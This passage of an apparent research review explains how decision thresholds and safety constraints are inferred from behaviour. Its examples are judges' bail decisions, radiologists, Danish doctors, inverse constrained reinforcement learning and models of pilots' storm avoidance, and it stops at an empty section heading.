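Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2025) ask in *Revealed Information* what an analyst can infer from how often someone takes each action, without knowing what information the person had or how the actions relate to outcomes. In one example, the analyst knows only how often a judge granted bail. If the judge's beliefs and preferences could be anything, the analyst can infer nothing, because a judge who is indifferent between granting and refusing bail could grant it at any frequency.

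The frequency becomes informative once the analyst knows the average risk and assumes that the operator's beliefs are right on average. For a yes-or-no decision, the limits on the threshold *c* can be worked out by hand. Let *r* be the average risk and *a* the share of cases in which the operator acted. The operator acts only when the risk seems to be at least *c*, so those cases contribute at least *a* × *c* to the average. It follows that *c* is at most *r*/*a*. In the other cases the risk is at most *c*. Even if every case in which the operator acted was certain to end in harm, the average could be no more than *a* + (1 − *a*)*c*. Putting the two limits together gives

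$$\frac{r-a}{1-a}\;\le\; c\;\le\;\frac{r}{a}$$

For the 2% flights, *r* is 0.02 and *a* is 0.5. The upper limit is 4% and the lower limit is below zero, so the threshold could be anything from 0 to 4%. We can conclude only that the pilot treats a missed storm as at least 24 times as bad as a wasted detour. Rare detours would rule out low thresholds instead of high ones. If the pilot had detoured on only 1% of these flights, the lower limit would be about 1% and the upper limit would rule nothing out.

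Outcomes narrow the range of possible thresholds. If 0.5% of the flights that went on ended in harm, and the average risk of 2% is right, then the avoided storms had an average risk of 3.5%. The threshold must lie between 0.5% and 3.5%. More flights of the same kind would not narrow it further, because the remaining doubt is about what the pilot could see, not chance variation in the sample.

These limits also depend on what the operator believes. If the pilot thinks such flights have an average risk of 6%, the upper limit rises from 4% to 12%. Doval and colleagues therefore describe which combinations of beliefs and costs fit the actions, without singling one out.

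### Judges and near-random assignment

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) extends this reasoning to records with selective labels and allows the operator to have any private information. These assumptions are weak, so the analyst can obtain only a range for the threshold. The range is sometimes empty, in which case the analyst learns that the operator is misjudging risk.

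Suppose a pilot's flights are split into day and night, and a detour costs the same in both. If 4% of the night flights that continued without a detour ended in harm, the pilot's risk threshold is at least 4%. If at most 3.5% of the daytime detours prevented harm, the threshold is at most 3.5%. No single threshold satisfies both conditions, whatever information the pilot had. The pilot could do better by detouring more at night and less by day.

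This argument requires the analyst to assume that some recorded characteristics, such as the time of day, affect the risk but not the costs. Otherwise the pilot could have one threshold for the day and another for the night. The analyst also needs a limit on how much harm the protective actions prevented. Rambachan proves that without such a limit, any record would fit an operator with perfect private information.

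Near-random assignment can supply the limit. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges in rotation, so a strict judge and a lenient one see similar people. Of every 100 defendants, the lenient judge releases 80, and 16 of them fail to appear in court. If released, the other 20 might all have failed to appear too, so the most that could fail to appear is 36 of the 100. The strict judge releases 60, of whom 9 fail to appear, which leaves at most 27 of the 40 detained, or 67.5%. The strict judge's threshold for detention therefore lies between 15%, the rate among the defendants that judge released, and 67.5%.

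Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the method to arrests between 2008 and 2013. They focused on the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom had heard at least 5,000. Judges were assigned close to randomly within a given court and shift. Rambachan and Ludwig divided defendants into ten groups by predicted risk and asked whether any threshold could explain each judge's decisions.

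No consistent threshold could explain the decisions of at least 20% of the judges when a judge's costs could differ by the defendant's race and age. The figure was 32% when costs could differ by race and by whether the charge was a felony. These judges responded too little to risk, as if the gap between the safest and riskiest defendants were smaller than it was. The largest contradictions all came from the two lowest-risk and two highest-risk groups. In the middle groups, every judge's decisions fitted some threshold. An analyst checking whether an operator has a consistent threshold therefore needs extreme cases as well as borderline ones.

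The 20% is a lower limit, because the method doesn't count a decision as a mistake if some private information could justify it. But the figure also depends on the assumption about costs. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances that a judge learns about in court. If these make a defendant more likely to miss a court date and also make detention more harmful, a judge who takes both into account could wrongly appear to misjudge risk. When Rambachan and Ludwig broadened the definition of harm to include any new arrest as well as a failure to appear, the share of judges whose decisions fitted no threshold rose to at least 64%.

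An analyst can also use near-random assignment to estimate the average risk, which the limits in the storm example assumed was known. If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be a direct estimate. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the assignment of New York judges to estimate average misconduct risk separately for white and Black defendants. These averages let them separate differences in risk from differences in treatment, which release rates alone combine. They attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates to differences in treatment.

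### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Caution is also hard to separate from skill when comparing operators. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024) explain in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* that averages are particularly misleading here. Suppose a bold pilot avoids 50% of dangerous storms and 2% of harmless ones, while a cautious pilot avoids 98% and 50%. They are equally good at reading storms, each with a sensitivity (d′) of about 2. On average, they avoid 74% of dangerous storms and 26% of harmless ones. A single pilot of the same skill who avoided 26% of harmless storms would avoid about 91% of dangerous ones. An algorithm could therefore beat the pilots' average without reading storms any better than either of them.

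This concern applies to the data that Feng and colleagues studied, from pre-pregnancy check-ups in China. Some doctors classed almost every patient as high-risk and others hardly any. Among doctors with at least 300 diagnoses, the false alarm rate averaged 24%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Feng and colleagues compared the algorithm with each doctor separately and concluded that it outperformed 46% of them. They assumed that each doctor applies one threshold to all patients, but that thresholds may differ between doctors.

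Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, measured skill and caution together. They used 4.7 million chest X-rays from US Veterans Health Administration emergency departments, read by 3,199 radiologists. The hospitals usually gave each X-ray to whoever was on call, so radiologists at the same place and time saw similar patients. Once a patient has had antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether the patient had pneumonia. But the researchers could count misses, which they defined as cases where an undiagnosed patient returned and received a pneumonia diagnosis within ten days.

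If all radiologists were equally skilled, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often would miss fewer cases. But those who diagnosed more also missed more, so differences in caution cannot fully explain their diagnoses. The less skilled radiologists raised more false alarms and also overlooked more disease.

Comparing radiologists' diagnosis and miss rates requires no model of what they see, but it ranks only some of them by skill. Someone who diagnoses 12% of patients and misses 1.5% must be less skilled than someone who diagnoses 9% and misses 0.5%. If the first radiologist missed 0.5% and the second 1.5%, they might differ in skill, in caution or in both. Without a model, Chan and colleagues could say only that the overall rate of pneumonia lay between 1.5% and 7.3%.

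To get single figures, they assumed that a patient's true condition and the radiologist's impression of it both follow bell curves, and that the correlation between the two measures the radiologist's skill. The correlation averaged 0.85, with 0.76 at the 10th percentile and 0.93 at the 90th. The average radiologist treated a miss as 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm, which implies a threshold of about 13%. At the 10th and 90th percentiles, the weights were 5.60 and 7.91, which imply thresholds of about 15% and 11%.

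The radiologists' thresholds were fairly similar, even though their decisions differed. Removing differences in skill from the model reduced variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and in miss rates by 78%. Removing differences in preference reduced variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on misses.

The model also explains why less skilled radiologists might sensibly diagnose more patients. When a miss is much worse than a false alarm, a radiologist who reads X-rays less accurately has reason to diagnose on weaker evidence. An aid that forced everyone to use the same evidence cut-off could therefore do harm. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, even the best common cut-off was worse than letting radiologists choose their own, because it led to more misses.

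Their main findings held up in the 44 hospital groups where the assignment of patients looked most random, but the 6.71 still depends on the assumed bell curves and on radiologists knowing how skilled they are. An overconfident radiologist will usually diagnose too few patients, which will appear in the model as less concern about misses. In the model, a preference is anything that moves a radiologist away from the best cut-off for their skill.

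### Danish doctors and the delayed laboratory test

The selective labels problem does not arise when the truth becomes known whatever the operator does. Ribers and Ullrich (2020), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill*, found such a case in Danish general practice. A doctor who suspects a urinary tract infection can send a urine sample to a laboratory, but the result usually takes at least two days, so the doctor has to decide whether to prescribe antibiotics before it arrives. The result shows whether bacteria were present, both in patients who received antibiotics and in those who did not.

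Ribers and Ullrich studied 42,480 tests from 194 clinics. They first trained an algorithm to predict the test result from 1,215 recorded variables, including past prescriptions and test results. They then modelled each doctor as having two noisy sources of information. One is the patient's recorded history, which the algorithm also uses. The other is private and includes quick tests in the clinic and the patient's account of the symptoms. Cases where the two sources conflict are especially informative, because the doctor's choice shows which one the doctor relies on.

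In this model, prescribing does some harm even when the patient has an infection, because it promotes antibiotic resistance. Waiting harms only infected patients. A doctor prescribes when the probability of infection exceeds the harm of prescribing divided by the harm of leaving an infected patient to wait. This threshold averaged 0.56 across clinics, with a standard deviation of 0.13. That is high compared with the other medical thresholds so far, but a doctor who waits can still prescribe once the result arrives.

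Doctors relied more on the clinical examination than on the recorded history. About 40% of clinics seemed to make no use of the history at all. An analyst who assumed that these doctors were acting on the algorithm's risk estimate would have badly misdescribed their decisions, even though the doctors had access, in principle, to all the data behind the estimate.

These are single thresholds, one per clinic, and they again depend on the model. The model requires the information to be normally distributed and the algorithm's predictions to be unbiased for each clinic's patients. Ribers and Ullrich could not reject the second assumption for 160 of the 194 clinics, and their results changed little when they left out the other 34. The thresholds also apply only to patients whose doctors ordered a test, and these patients are probably the more doubtful cases.

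The practical conclusion has changed more than the method. In the 2020 simulations, giving doctors the algorithm's predictions cut antibiotic prescriptions by 25% without changing the doctors' thresholds. A later version, *Machine predictions and human decisions with variation in payoffs and skill* (Ribers and Ullrich, 2023), covers 36,972 consultations in 175 clinics. It concludes that predictions would make prescribing more efficient but that doctors would also need incentives to prescribe less. A simple rule based on predicted risk reduced prescriptions by 8.9%, partly because it replaced the doctors' own weighing of the trade-offs. A designer who credited the whole reduction to better information would be changing the threshold without realising it.

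Weather records could support a design like the Danish one, because a storm is just as strong whether or not a given pilot flies through it. Later radar images and turbulence reports from other aircraft could show how dangerous an avoided storm was. An analyst could then estimate much more accurately how much harm the detours prevented, and so narrow the range for the threshold. To estimate a single threshold, the analyst would still need a model of what the pilot could see from the cockpit.

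## How are limits inferred when the operator acts over time?

A threshold for single decisions applies to each storm on a flight separately. Suppose a pilot's route crosses two storm areas, each with a risk of 0.4% and each avoidable by a ten-minute detour. The pilot crosses the first and goes round the second. No single-decision threshold explains this unless the pilot was exactly indifferent, but a limit of 0.5% on the risk of the whole flight would. *Constraint inference* is the attempt to recover such limits from sequences of actions. Most research on it comes from robotics, where engineers want a machine to learn from demonstrations what it must not do.

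### Limits on a whole trip

The usual model is a *constrained decision process*. At each step the operator is in some state, such as a position with a certain amount of fuel and a certain kind of weather. The operator chooses an action, which earns a reward, may do harm, and leads (partly by chance) to the next state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The operator follows the policy that earns the most reward while the expected total harm stays within a budget *B*:

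$$\max_{\text{policy}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t H_t\Big]\le B$$

Here *R<sub>t</sub>* and *H<sub>t</sub>* are the reward and the harm at step *t*. For a pilot, the reward might be the time saved.

Because the budget applies to the average, a single trip may exceed it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of budget a soft limit. A hard limit allows only the smallest possible harm, usually zero, on every trip. No flight has an accident risk of zero, so hard limits suit rules about places ("never enter the core of a storm") better than rules about risk.

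An average can hide rare disasters. Let *H* count minutes of severe turbulence, with a budget of 1 minute. A flight with a 1% chance of 60 minutes has an average of 0.6 and is allowed, while a flight that is certain to have 2 minutes is not. Many pilots would prefer it the other way round. The probabilistic version of the model puts a ceiling δ on the chance that total harm exceeds some level *L*:

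$$P\Big(\sum_t H_t > L\Big)\le\delta$$

With *L* at 10 minutes and δ at 0.5%, the first flight breaks the limit and the second stays within it. Here δ is the acceptable risk, whereas in the sample-size formula it measured doubt about an estimate. If the harm is a single event such as an accident, and *L* is zero, the two versions agree, because the expected number of accidents equals the chance of one.

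An analyst can also set the ceiling for each step. Liu and colleagues describe a 2021 version by McPherson and colleagues, which permits an action only if the chance that it leads directly to a forbidden state is below a set level. This is the version most similar to the threshold for single decisions, but small risks add up over many steps. At 0.01% a minute, a 50-minute flight has a risk of about 0.5% and a 100-minute flight about 1%. If pilots fly trips of different lengths, a fixed ceiling per minute and a fixed ceiling per flight therefore can't both describe the risk they accept.

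### Inferring the limit by trial and comparison

The standard method is *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*. The analyst proposes a constraint, then uses reinforcement learning, in which software finds a good policy by trial and error, to compute the best behaviour under that constraint. The analyst compares this behaviour with what the operator did and revises the constraint, repeating the process until the two match.

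Suppose a pilot can choose among three routes and takes the middle one:

| Route | Time | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 60 minutes | 0.1% |
| Middle | 50 minutes | 0.5% |
| Short | 45 minutes | 2% |

The loop starts with no constraint, so the best choice is the short route. The pilot gave up the five minutes that route would have saved, so the analyst infers that its 2% risk was unacceptable. With a limit below 2%, the best permitted route is the middle one, which matches the pilot's choice, and the loop stops. The pilot accepted that route's 0.5% risk, so the limit is at least 0.5% but below 2%.

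Real problems have too many possible paths to list, and real operators are inconsistent. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) therefore looks for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable. The model behind it extends the noisy choice of the logistic model to whole paths. Each permitted path has a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, and forbidden paths have a probability of zero. If five extra minutes make a route about 37% as likely, the three routes have these chances:

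| Routes permitted | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 70.5% | 26% | 3.5% |
| Middle and long | – | 88% | 12% |
| Middle only | – | 100% | – |

Suppose the pilot took the middle route on ten flights in a row. The probability of this is about 1 in 700,000 if no route is forbidden and 28% if the short route is forbidden. Forbidding the long route as well would raise it to 100%, even though the long route is the safest of the three. If analysts consider only fit, anything the operator happened not to do will look forbidden. They therefore add a penalty for the size of the constraint and keep only the prohibitions that make the observed behaviour much more probable. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extended the approach to continuous positions and speeds, using a neural network to represent the constraint.

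Preferring the smallest constraint means inferring the highest risk limit that fits the pilot's choice, which is just below 2%. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) takes the opposite approach and counts as safe only the policies that operators demonstrated and mixtures of them. A mixture, such as choosing between two policies by coin toss, stays within the harm budget if both policies do, because expected harm averages. On the three routes, this approach would put the limit at 0.5%. The fourfold gap between the two limits comes entirely from the choice of convention, and a designer who receives only one of them will not see that gap.

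### A fixed limit or a price of risk

The pilot may have had no limit and instead weighed time against risk, counting each percentage point of risk as λ extra minutes. The middle route is then at least as good as the long one if 50 + 0.5λ is at most 60 + 0.1λ, so λ is at most 25. It is at least as good as the short one if 50 + 0.5λ is at most 45 + 2λ, so λ is at least 3.3. Any λ from 3.3 to 25 explains the choice as well as a fixed limit does.

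The two explanations lead to different behaviour elsewhere:

| New choice | Fixed limit (0.5% to 2%) | Price (3.3 to 25 minutes per point) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes at 0.5%, or 45 minutes at 2% | 90 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 51 minutes at 0.1%, or 50 minutes at 0.5% | 50 minutes | 51 minutes |

In the first row, avoiding the risk adds 45 minutes, which only a risk weight of 30 or more would justify. In the second, a pilot with a fixed limit accepts an extra 0.4 points of risk to save one minute, because such a pilot ignores risk below the limit. These predictions hold across the whole range of limits and weights, so seeing the pilot make one such choice would favour one explanation over the other, whereas more flights with the original three routes would not.

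In the formula for single decisions, operators weigh expected harm against what they give up to avoid it. With a fixed limit, they instead keep expected harm below a set level. The two can be hard to tell apart within one unchanging setting, because a suitable weight on harm usually produces the same behaviour as a limit. Some researchers have therefore asked whether constraints are needed at all. They add the constraint to the reward as a penalty and use ordinary reward inference, which is simpler.

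Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They proved upper limits on the number of samples each approach needs, and the limit is lower for learning a penalty. The gap between the limits grows with the planning horizon. It is a factor of about 100, ignoring other constants, when each step counts 90% as much as the one before. The true gap could be smaller, although the penalty method also learned faster in their experiments.

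A learned penalty can fail in a new environment. In an example from Yue and colleagues, an unsafe shortcut is worth 2 and a safe path 1, so a penalty slightly above 1 is enough to explain why the expert avoids the shortcut. If the shortcut then becomes a little more rewarding and the safe path a little less, that penalty is too small to deter an agent from taking the shortcut, but a hard constraint still rules it out. Yue and colleagues tested this on four small grid worlds, in which a simulated agent had to reach a target without entering forbidden squares. They then raised the reward at the target from 1 to between 2 and 15, and the chance of a random move from 5% to 10%. In the changed worlds, the learned penalties led to unsafe paths, whereas the learned constraints kept the agent out of the forbidden squares.

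This is good evidence for learning a constraint when there is a place nobody should enter, but it is weaker for accident risk. Yue and colleagues prove a guarantee for hard limits and show that it fails for soft ones, although learned constraints still withstand changes in reward better than penalties do. The evidence also doesn't show which theory describes a given pilot. If pilots trade risk against time, an aid with a fixed limit will send them on 45-minute detours they would never have chosen.

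### Limits that never bind, and harm without a scale

Suppose the pilot takes the fastest route, which lasts 45 minutes and has a risk of only 0.2%. The pilot's limit must be at least 0.2%, but it could be 1% or 50%, because the pilot would have made the same choice with no limit at all. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) sets out the optimality conditions behind this. At each step, either the operator is exactly at the limit or the limit's Lagrange multiplier is zero, which means that relaxing the limit would gain nothing. In the second case, the limit doesn't affect the operator's behaviour, so observing that behaviour can't identify the limit's value.

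A fair-weather record therefore gives only a lower bound on tolerance. An upper bound requires a case where the operator gave something up to avoid a risk, as the pilot on the middle route gave up five minutes. It is a mistake to take the highest risk in a record as the operators' limit, because it may just be the highest risk that arose that season. An aid set to that level would then warn too early.

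Zhang and colleagues build on the idea of forgone rewards. They train a model of the vehicle's motion on the demonstrations and use it to generate nearby paths that would have earned more reward. They treat these paths as evidence of a constraint because the expert did not take them. The method finds the boundary without driving a vehicle into danger, which many earlier methods risked during training. In simulated robot tasks, it recovered constraints better than the existing methods that learn from a fixed dataset.

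The inference is only as reliable as the analyst's account of the reward. If the short route was closed to traffic, or the airline charges pilots for rough rides, the pilot may have rejected it for reasons unrelated to accident risk, so the choice no longer implies an upper bound of 2%.

A budget also needs a unit. Multiplying every harm and the budget by ten leaves the operator's best behaviour unchanged, so learned budgets of 0.3 and 3 can describe the same limit until the analyst fixes the scale of harm. If *H* is 1 for an accident and 0 otherwise, the budget is in accidents per trip. If *H* counts minutes spent within 20 miles of a storm, the budget is in minutes, and converting it to a risk requires separate evidence on how dangerous those minutes are. Many methods also discount later steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, an accident after an hour counts only 55% as much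 as one at take-off, which few pilots would accept.

Fixing the scale allows a check on the result. A trade-off of 3.3 to 25 minutes per percentage point of risk means that certain harm would be as bad as 5.6 to 42 hours of extra flying. That is believable if harm means a damaged aircraft that needs an inspection. If harm means a fatal crash, those figures are absurdly low, and more likely the pilot was respecting a limit or the model overstates the risk.

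### Limits that depend on the vehicle and the person

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, even with ideal data, constraint inference recovers all the states from which failure has become inevitable, not just the states in which failure has happened. An expert avoids both equally, so safe demonstrations cannot distinguish them. For example, a driver keeps away from a tree partly because hitting it would be bad and partly because cars can't stop at once, and the inferred constraint combines the two reasons.

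They tested this with two simulated cars that steered around the same circular obstacle, using about 200 demonstrations for each. The car with weaker steering and speed control had a larger region of inevitable failure and a correspondingly larger learned constraint. Applying that constraint to the more agile car would make it needlessly cautious. Similarly, a storm-avoidance distance learned from airliners would include the room an airliner needs to turn, and could be too strict for a small aircraft that turns more tightly.

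Two operators may respect the same limit and still fly different routes because one is in a hurry. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, by Kim, Swamy and colleagues, uses several tasks to infer the constraints they have in common, such as that a kitchen robot should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Varied tasks also make it more likely that the limit will bind in at least one of them. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) drops the assumption that all the experts have the same preferences. It groups the demonstrations and estimates separate preferences for each group, along with one shared set of constraints. That would suit a mixed fleet, provided that its operators share the same limit. If cargo and passenger pilots have different limits, the method could wrongly attribute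 the difference to their preferences.

Yoo and Seo (2025), in *DIAL*, try to correct for demonstrators who are too bold or too timid. They learn a full distribution of harm from several tasks and let the user choose how much weight to give its worst outcomes. This helps adapt a robot to a more dangerous setting, but the resulting threshold is then set by the user rather than inferred from operators' behaviour.

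### Random environments and stated confidence

*Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Liu, 2024) also uses the distribution of harm. Xu and Liu argue that human experts guard against bad outcomes in uncertain surroundings, so a model based on average harm cannot reproduce their behaviour. Their method can limit the *conditional value at risk*, the average harm in the worst share of trips. For the flight with a 1% chance of 60 minutes of turbulence, the average is 0.6 minutes over all trips but 60 minutes over the worst 1%.

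An analyst who used the wrong risk measure would get contradictory results. Suppose a pilot accepts two certain minutes of turbulence but refuses a 1% chance of 60 minutes. If the analyst measures expected minutes, the pilot's budget appears to be both at least 2 minutes and below 0.6. If the analyst measures the worst 1% of outcomes, the limit is between 2 and 60 minutes. In simulations with random disturbances, Xu and Liu's method broke the true constraints less often than earlier methods and earned more reward while respecting them.

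Short records also make the inferred limit uncertain. Liu and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Subramanian and colleagues in which the user states a confidence level, say 95%, and receives a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one. The constraint is strict when there are few demonstrations and relaxes as more arrive, which also helps the user decide when to stop collecting them. Leaning towards strictness is sensible for a robot that must stay safe while it learns, but in a warning system a limit that is too strict produces false alarms. A designer of warnings would therefore want to know the loosest plausible limit as well as the strictest.

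### Tests on simulated robots

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*, provide one of the few tests with human demonstrators. People steered simulated robots by keyboard through four tasks, and each algorithm learned from the same 40 demonstrations per task. Their own method, SafeQIL, does not estimate an explicit limit. It gives low values to situations unlike those in the demonstrations, so that the robot tends to return to familiar ground. They compared it with several others, including VICRL, which estimates a distribution of possible constraints. The table gives the average safety cost, which is the simulator's score for violations, with the task reward in brackets:

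| Task | People | SafeQIL | VICRL | Learner that ignores safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 0 (11.4) | 34.2 (5.3) | 63.0 (21.9) | 49.2 (27.5) |
| Circle within boundaries | 0 (24.3) | 29.3 (27.1) | 5.5 (26.3) | 392.2 (58.8) |
| Press buttons | 0 (14.1) | 70.1 (−3.8) | 34.7 (−14.1) | 299.3 (19.5) |
| Push an object | 0 (7.5) | 57.2 (−0.6) | 55.8 (−9.1) | 245.4 (1.5) |

The people committed no violations, and no algorithm matched them. VICRL came close in the circling task, where the only constraint was a boundary, but in the goal task it was less safe than the learner that ignored safety. SafeQIL reduced violations in every task, but its reward was negative in the last two, and its results varied widely between training runs. It also produces no number a designer could use as a threshold.

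In the pushing task, even the learner that ignored safety earned a reward of only 1.5, against 7.5 for the people, so the computed "best" behaviour was worse than the human behaviour. This is a problem for the whole approach, because constraint inference depends on identifying rewards that the operator could have had but gave up, and an analyst cannot do that without being able to compute good behaviour. Flight planning is easier in this respect, since software can already calculate the time and fuel for any route.

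Most other tests are further from real operators. Liu and colleagues list benchmarks in which researchers added a limit, such as a maximum speed, to a simulated robot and checked whether an algorithm could find it. In the experiments of Yue and colleagues and of Qadri and colleagues, the demonstrators were algorithms that knew the limit. Even the benchmark built from recorded motorway traffic uses fixed limits of 40 metres per second and 20 metres between cars, although Liu and colleagues point out that a safe distance depends on speed, traffic and weather. Success on such tests means that an algorithm can recover a fixed limit when there is one and the reward is known, but an analyst would still need to find out whether pilots have fixed limits.

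For a real record, it may be better to start with a method closer to the three-route example. The analyst can list the routes open to each pilot, with their times and estimated risks, and work out which risk limits and which trade-offs between time and risk fit the choices. Days when the safe route was unusually long are especially informative, because a pilot with a fixed limit would still take it, while a pilot who trades risk against time might not.

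## What have the routes of pilots and ship masters in bad weather shown?

Each airline flight has a filed plan, so its records show both the route the pilot flew and any planned route the pilot gave up. Engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory have used such records since the mid-2000s to build the *Convective Weather Avoidance Model*. Convective weather is driven by rising warm air and consists chiefly of thunderstorms. The model estimates how likely pilots are to avoid each part of the sky, so that air traffic managers can judge which routes a storm will close. If managers assumed that every pilot followed the official 20-mile advice, they would close far more airspace than pilots avoid.

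### Deciding whether a pilot deviated

DeLaura and Evans (2006) presented the first version in *An Exploratory Study of Modeling Enroute Pilot Convective Storm Flight Deviation Behavior*. They studied more than 800 flights whose planned routes crossed significant weather on five days in the summer of 2003. All the flights were above 25,000 feet, in airspace managed from Indianapolis or Cleveland.

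A flight plan lists points on the ground but not when the aircraft will reach them. DeLaura and Evans therefore joined the points with a line and moved an imaginary aircraft along it at the real aircraft's speed. They defined an *encounter* as any stretch of at least two minutes in which this planned track crossed a storm top of 25,000 feet or more, or precipitation of at least level 2 on a six-level scale. For each encounter, they measured the average distance between the planned track and the one flown.

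Pilots stray from their planned routes in clear weather too, so the engineers needed a baseline. They took the flights from one clear day, removed obvious shortcuts and reroutes, and found that 90% of the remaining flights stayed within 12 km of their planned routes around Indianapolis and within 24 km around Cleveland. They counted an encounter with bad weather as a deviation if the flight's average distance from its planned route was larger than the baseline for that area.

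An analyst then checked every case by eye. Around Indianapolis, the automatic method had found 91% of the real deviations, and 11% of those it flagged were false. Around Cleveland, 44% of the flagged deviations were false. The weather there was mostly broad areas of rain containing weak storms, and even the analyst often could not tell why a pilot had turned. DeLaura and Evans gave up on a model for Cleveland. They based their predictions on 490 Indianapolis encounters, and the pilot deviated in about half of them. They had started with 595 but left out the unclear ones, which probably makes pilots look more predictable than they are.

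The baseline is unstable. In the conference version of the study, DeLaura and Evans could only speculate about why Cleveland's was twice as large, and suggested that one clear day might be too small a sample. A 2008 version used four clear days and a slightly different measure, and its baselines were between 7 and 10 km. By 2010 the usual figure was 20 km. A pilot who was 15 km off the planned track when passing a storm would therefore count as having taken a protective action under the 2008 baselines but not under the 20 km one.

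### From radar pictures to a map of avoidance

DeLaura and Evans calculated 31 statistics from lightning strikes and two radar measurements, then tested which ones best separated the pilots who deviated from those who did not. The two radar measurements mattered most. The *echo top* is the greatest height at which the radar receives a clear echo, which is roughly the height of the storm. *Vertically integrated liquid* is the amount of water the radar detects in a column of air, which indicates how heavy the precipitation is.

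The best predictor was the aircraft's altitude minus the height of the storm top. One of the better models misclassified 24.5% of encounters using this difference alone. Adding the share of the surrounding 60 km with heavy precipitation (level 3 or above) reduced the error to 21.2%, but adding three more measures, including lightning, raised it slightly. Height matters so much because a pilot at cruising altitude can often fly over a storm. When the storm tops were at least 6,000 feet below the aircraft, more than 70% of pilots carried on over them.

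To make a map, the engineers sort the encounters into groups with similar values of the two best predictors and calculate the share of pilots in each group who deviated. They smooth these shares and fill the gaps to get a table of probabilities. Suppose 8 of 10 pilots deviated when the storm top was 5,000 feet above them and heavy precipitation covered half the surrounding area. Every grid point on the map with similar conditions gets an avoidance probability of about 80%.

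The result is a *weather avoidance field*, with a separate layer for each altitude. The same storm might have an avoidance probability of 90% at 30,000 feet and 10% at 42,000. For planning, the software replaces the current radar picture with a forecast up to two hours ahead.

The storm height at each grid point is close to the highest value within a square 16 km wide. This extends the avoided area beyond the storm's edge to allow for the distance pilots keep. About three-quarters of deviating pilots passed within 25 km of the edge of the heavy precipitation, closer than the 20 nautical miles (37 km) that official advice suggests.

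### How well the model predicts pilots

DeLaura, Robinson and colleagues (2008), in *Modeling Convective Weather Avoidance in Enroute Airspace*, repeated the work with 1,955 encounters, adding Washington to the two earlier regions. They tried over 100 predictors, including storm growth and movement. Height relative to the storm top was again the best predictor, and most prediction errors occurred when the aircraft was level with the top or slightly below it. In one case, a flight at 33,000 feet made a wide detour around a storm, and ten minutes later another flight on the same airway, 3,000 feet higher, flew straight through it. DeLaura and colleagues had no predictor that could account for the difference.

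If the probabilities are calibrated, at least 80% of pilots should avoid a region that the model rates at 80% or more. Chan, Refai and DeLaura (2007), in *An Approach to Verify a Model for Translating Convective Weather Information*, checked this for the first version with 801 aircraft on two days in July 2006. Only 69% stayed clear of the region on one day and 62% on the other. But 85% and 75% departed from their plans in some way, and many of those flew through the region's edge. The model was trained on departures from the plan, so the 85% and 75% figures test its calibration. The lower figures matter to a designer who wants to draw a boundary on a screen and assume that pilots will stay outside it.

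Checking by eye limited all these studies to small samples. Matthews and DeLaura (2010), in *Evaluation of Enroute Convective Weather Avoidance Models*, describe a method that cut the share of misclassified deviations from about a third to just under 10%. It finds where the flight leaves its planned route and ignores weather more than 15 minutes beyond that point, because the pilot probably knew little about it. With this method they collected 5,235 encounters over 12 days, including 1,564 deviations.

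In *Assessment and Interpretation of En Route Weather Avoidance Fields*, published later that year, Matthews and DeLaura found that the probabilities were well calibrated on days the model had not learned from. They then predicted that a pilot would deviate if the planned track crossed any part of the map with a probability of 70% or more. This rule correctly predicted 998 of the 1,564 deviations, or 64%, and predicted another 314 that did not happen. It was wrong in 17% of encounters, compared with 30% for predicting that nobody would deviate.

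Matthews and DeLaura looked at every error. The largest groups were these:

| Type of error | What happened | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| False prediction (314) | The pilot made only a small detour | 80 |
| | The pilot crossed broad, gentle rain with high tops | 73 |
| | The storm lay across the route, so crossing it was quick | 39 |
| Missed deviation (566) | The pilot avoided small isolated storms, or all weather | 323 |
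| | The pilot avoided a storm's anvil | 120 |

The 80 small detours are hardly errors, because these pilots did avoid the storm, though by less than the 20 km baseline. The errors on gentle rain and anvils are a real weakness of the model. An anvil is the cloud that high winds carry ahead of a storm, and pilots avoid it because it is often turbulent. On radar it looks much like the harmless rain behind the storm, so no threshold lets the model predict both correctly.

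The model also did worse on some kinds of day. On 4 June 2007, when small scattered storms covered the region, pilots deviated about half the time over much of the range of both predictors, so the predictors were little help in predicting whether a pilot would deviate.

### Lower altitudes, arrivals and departures

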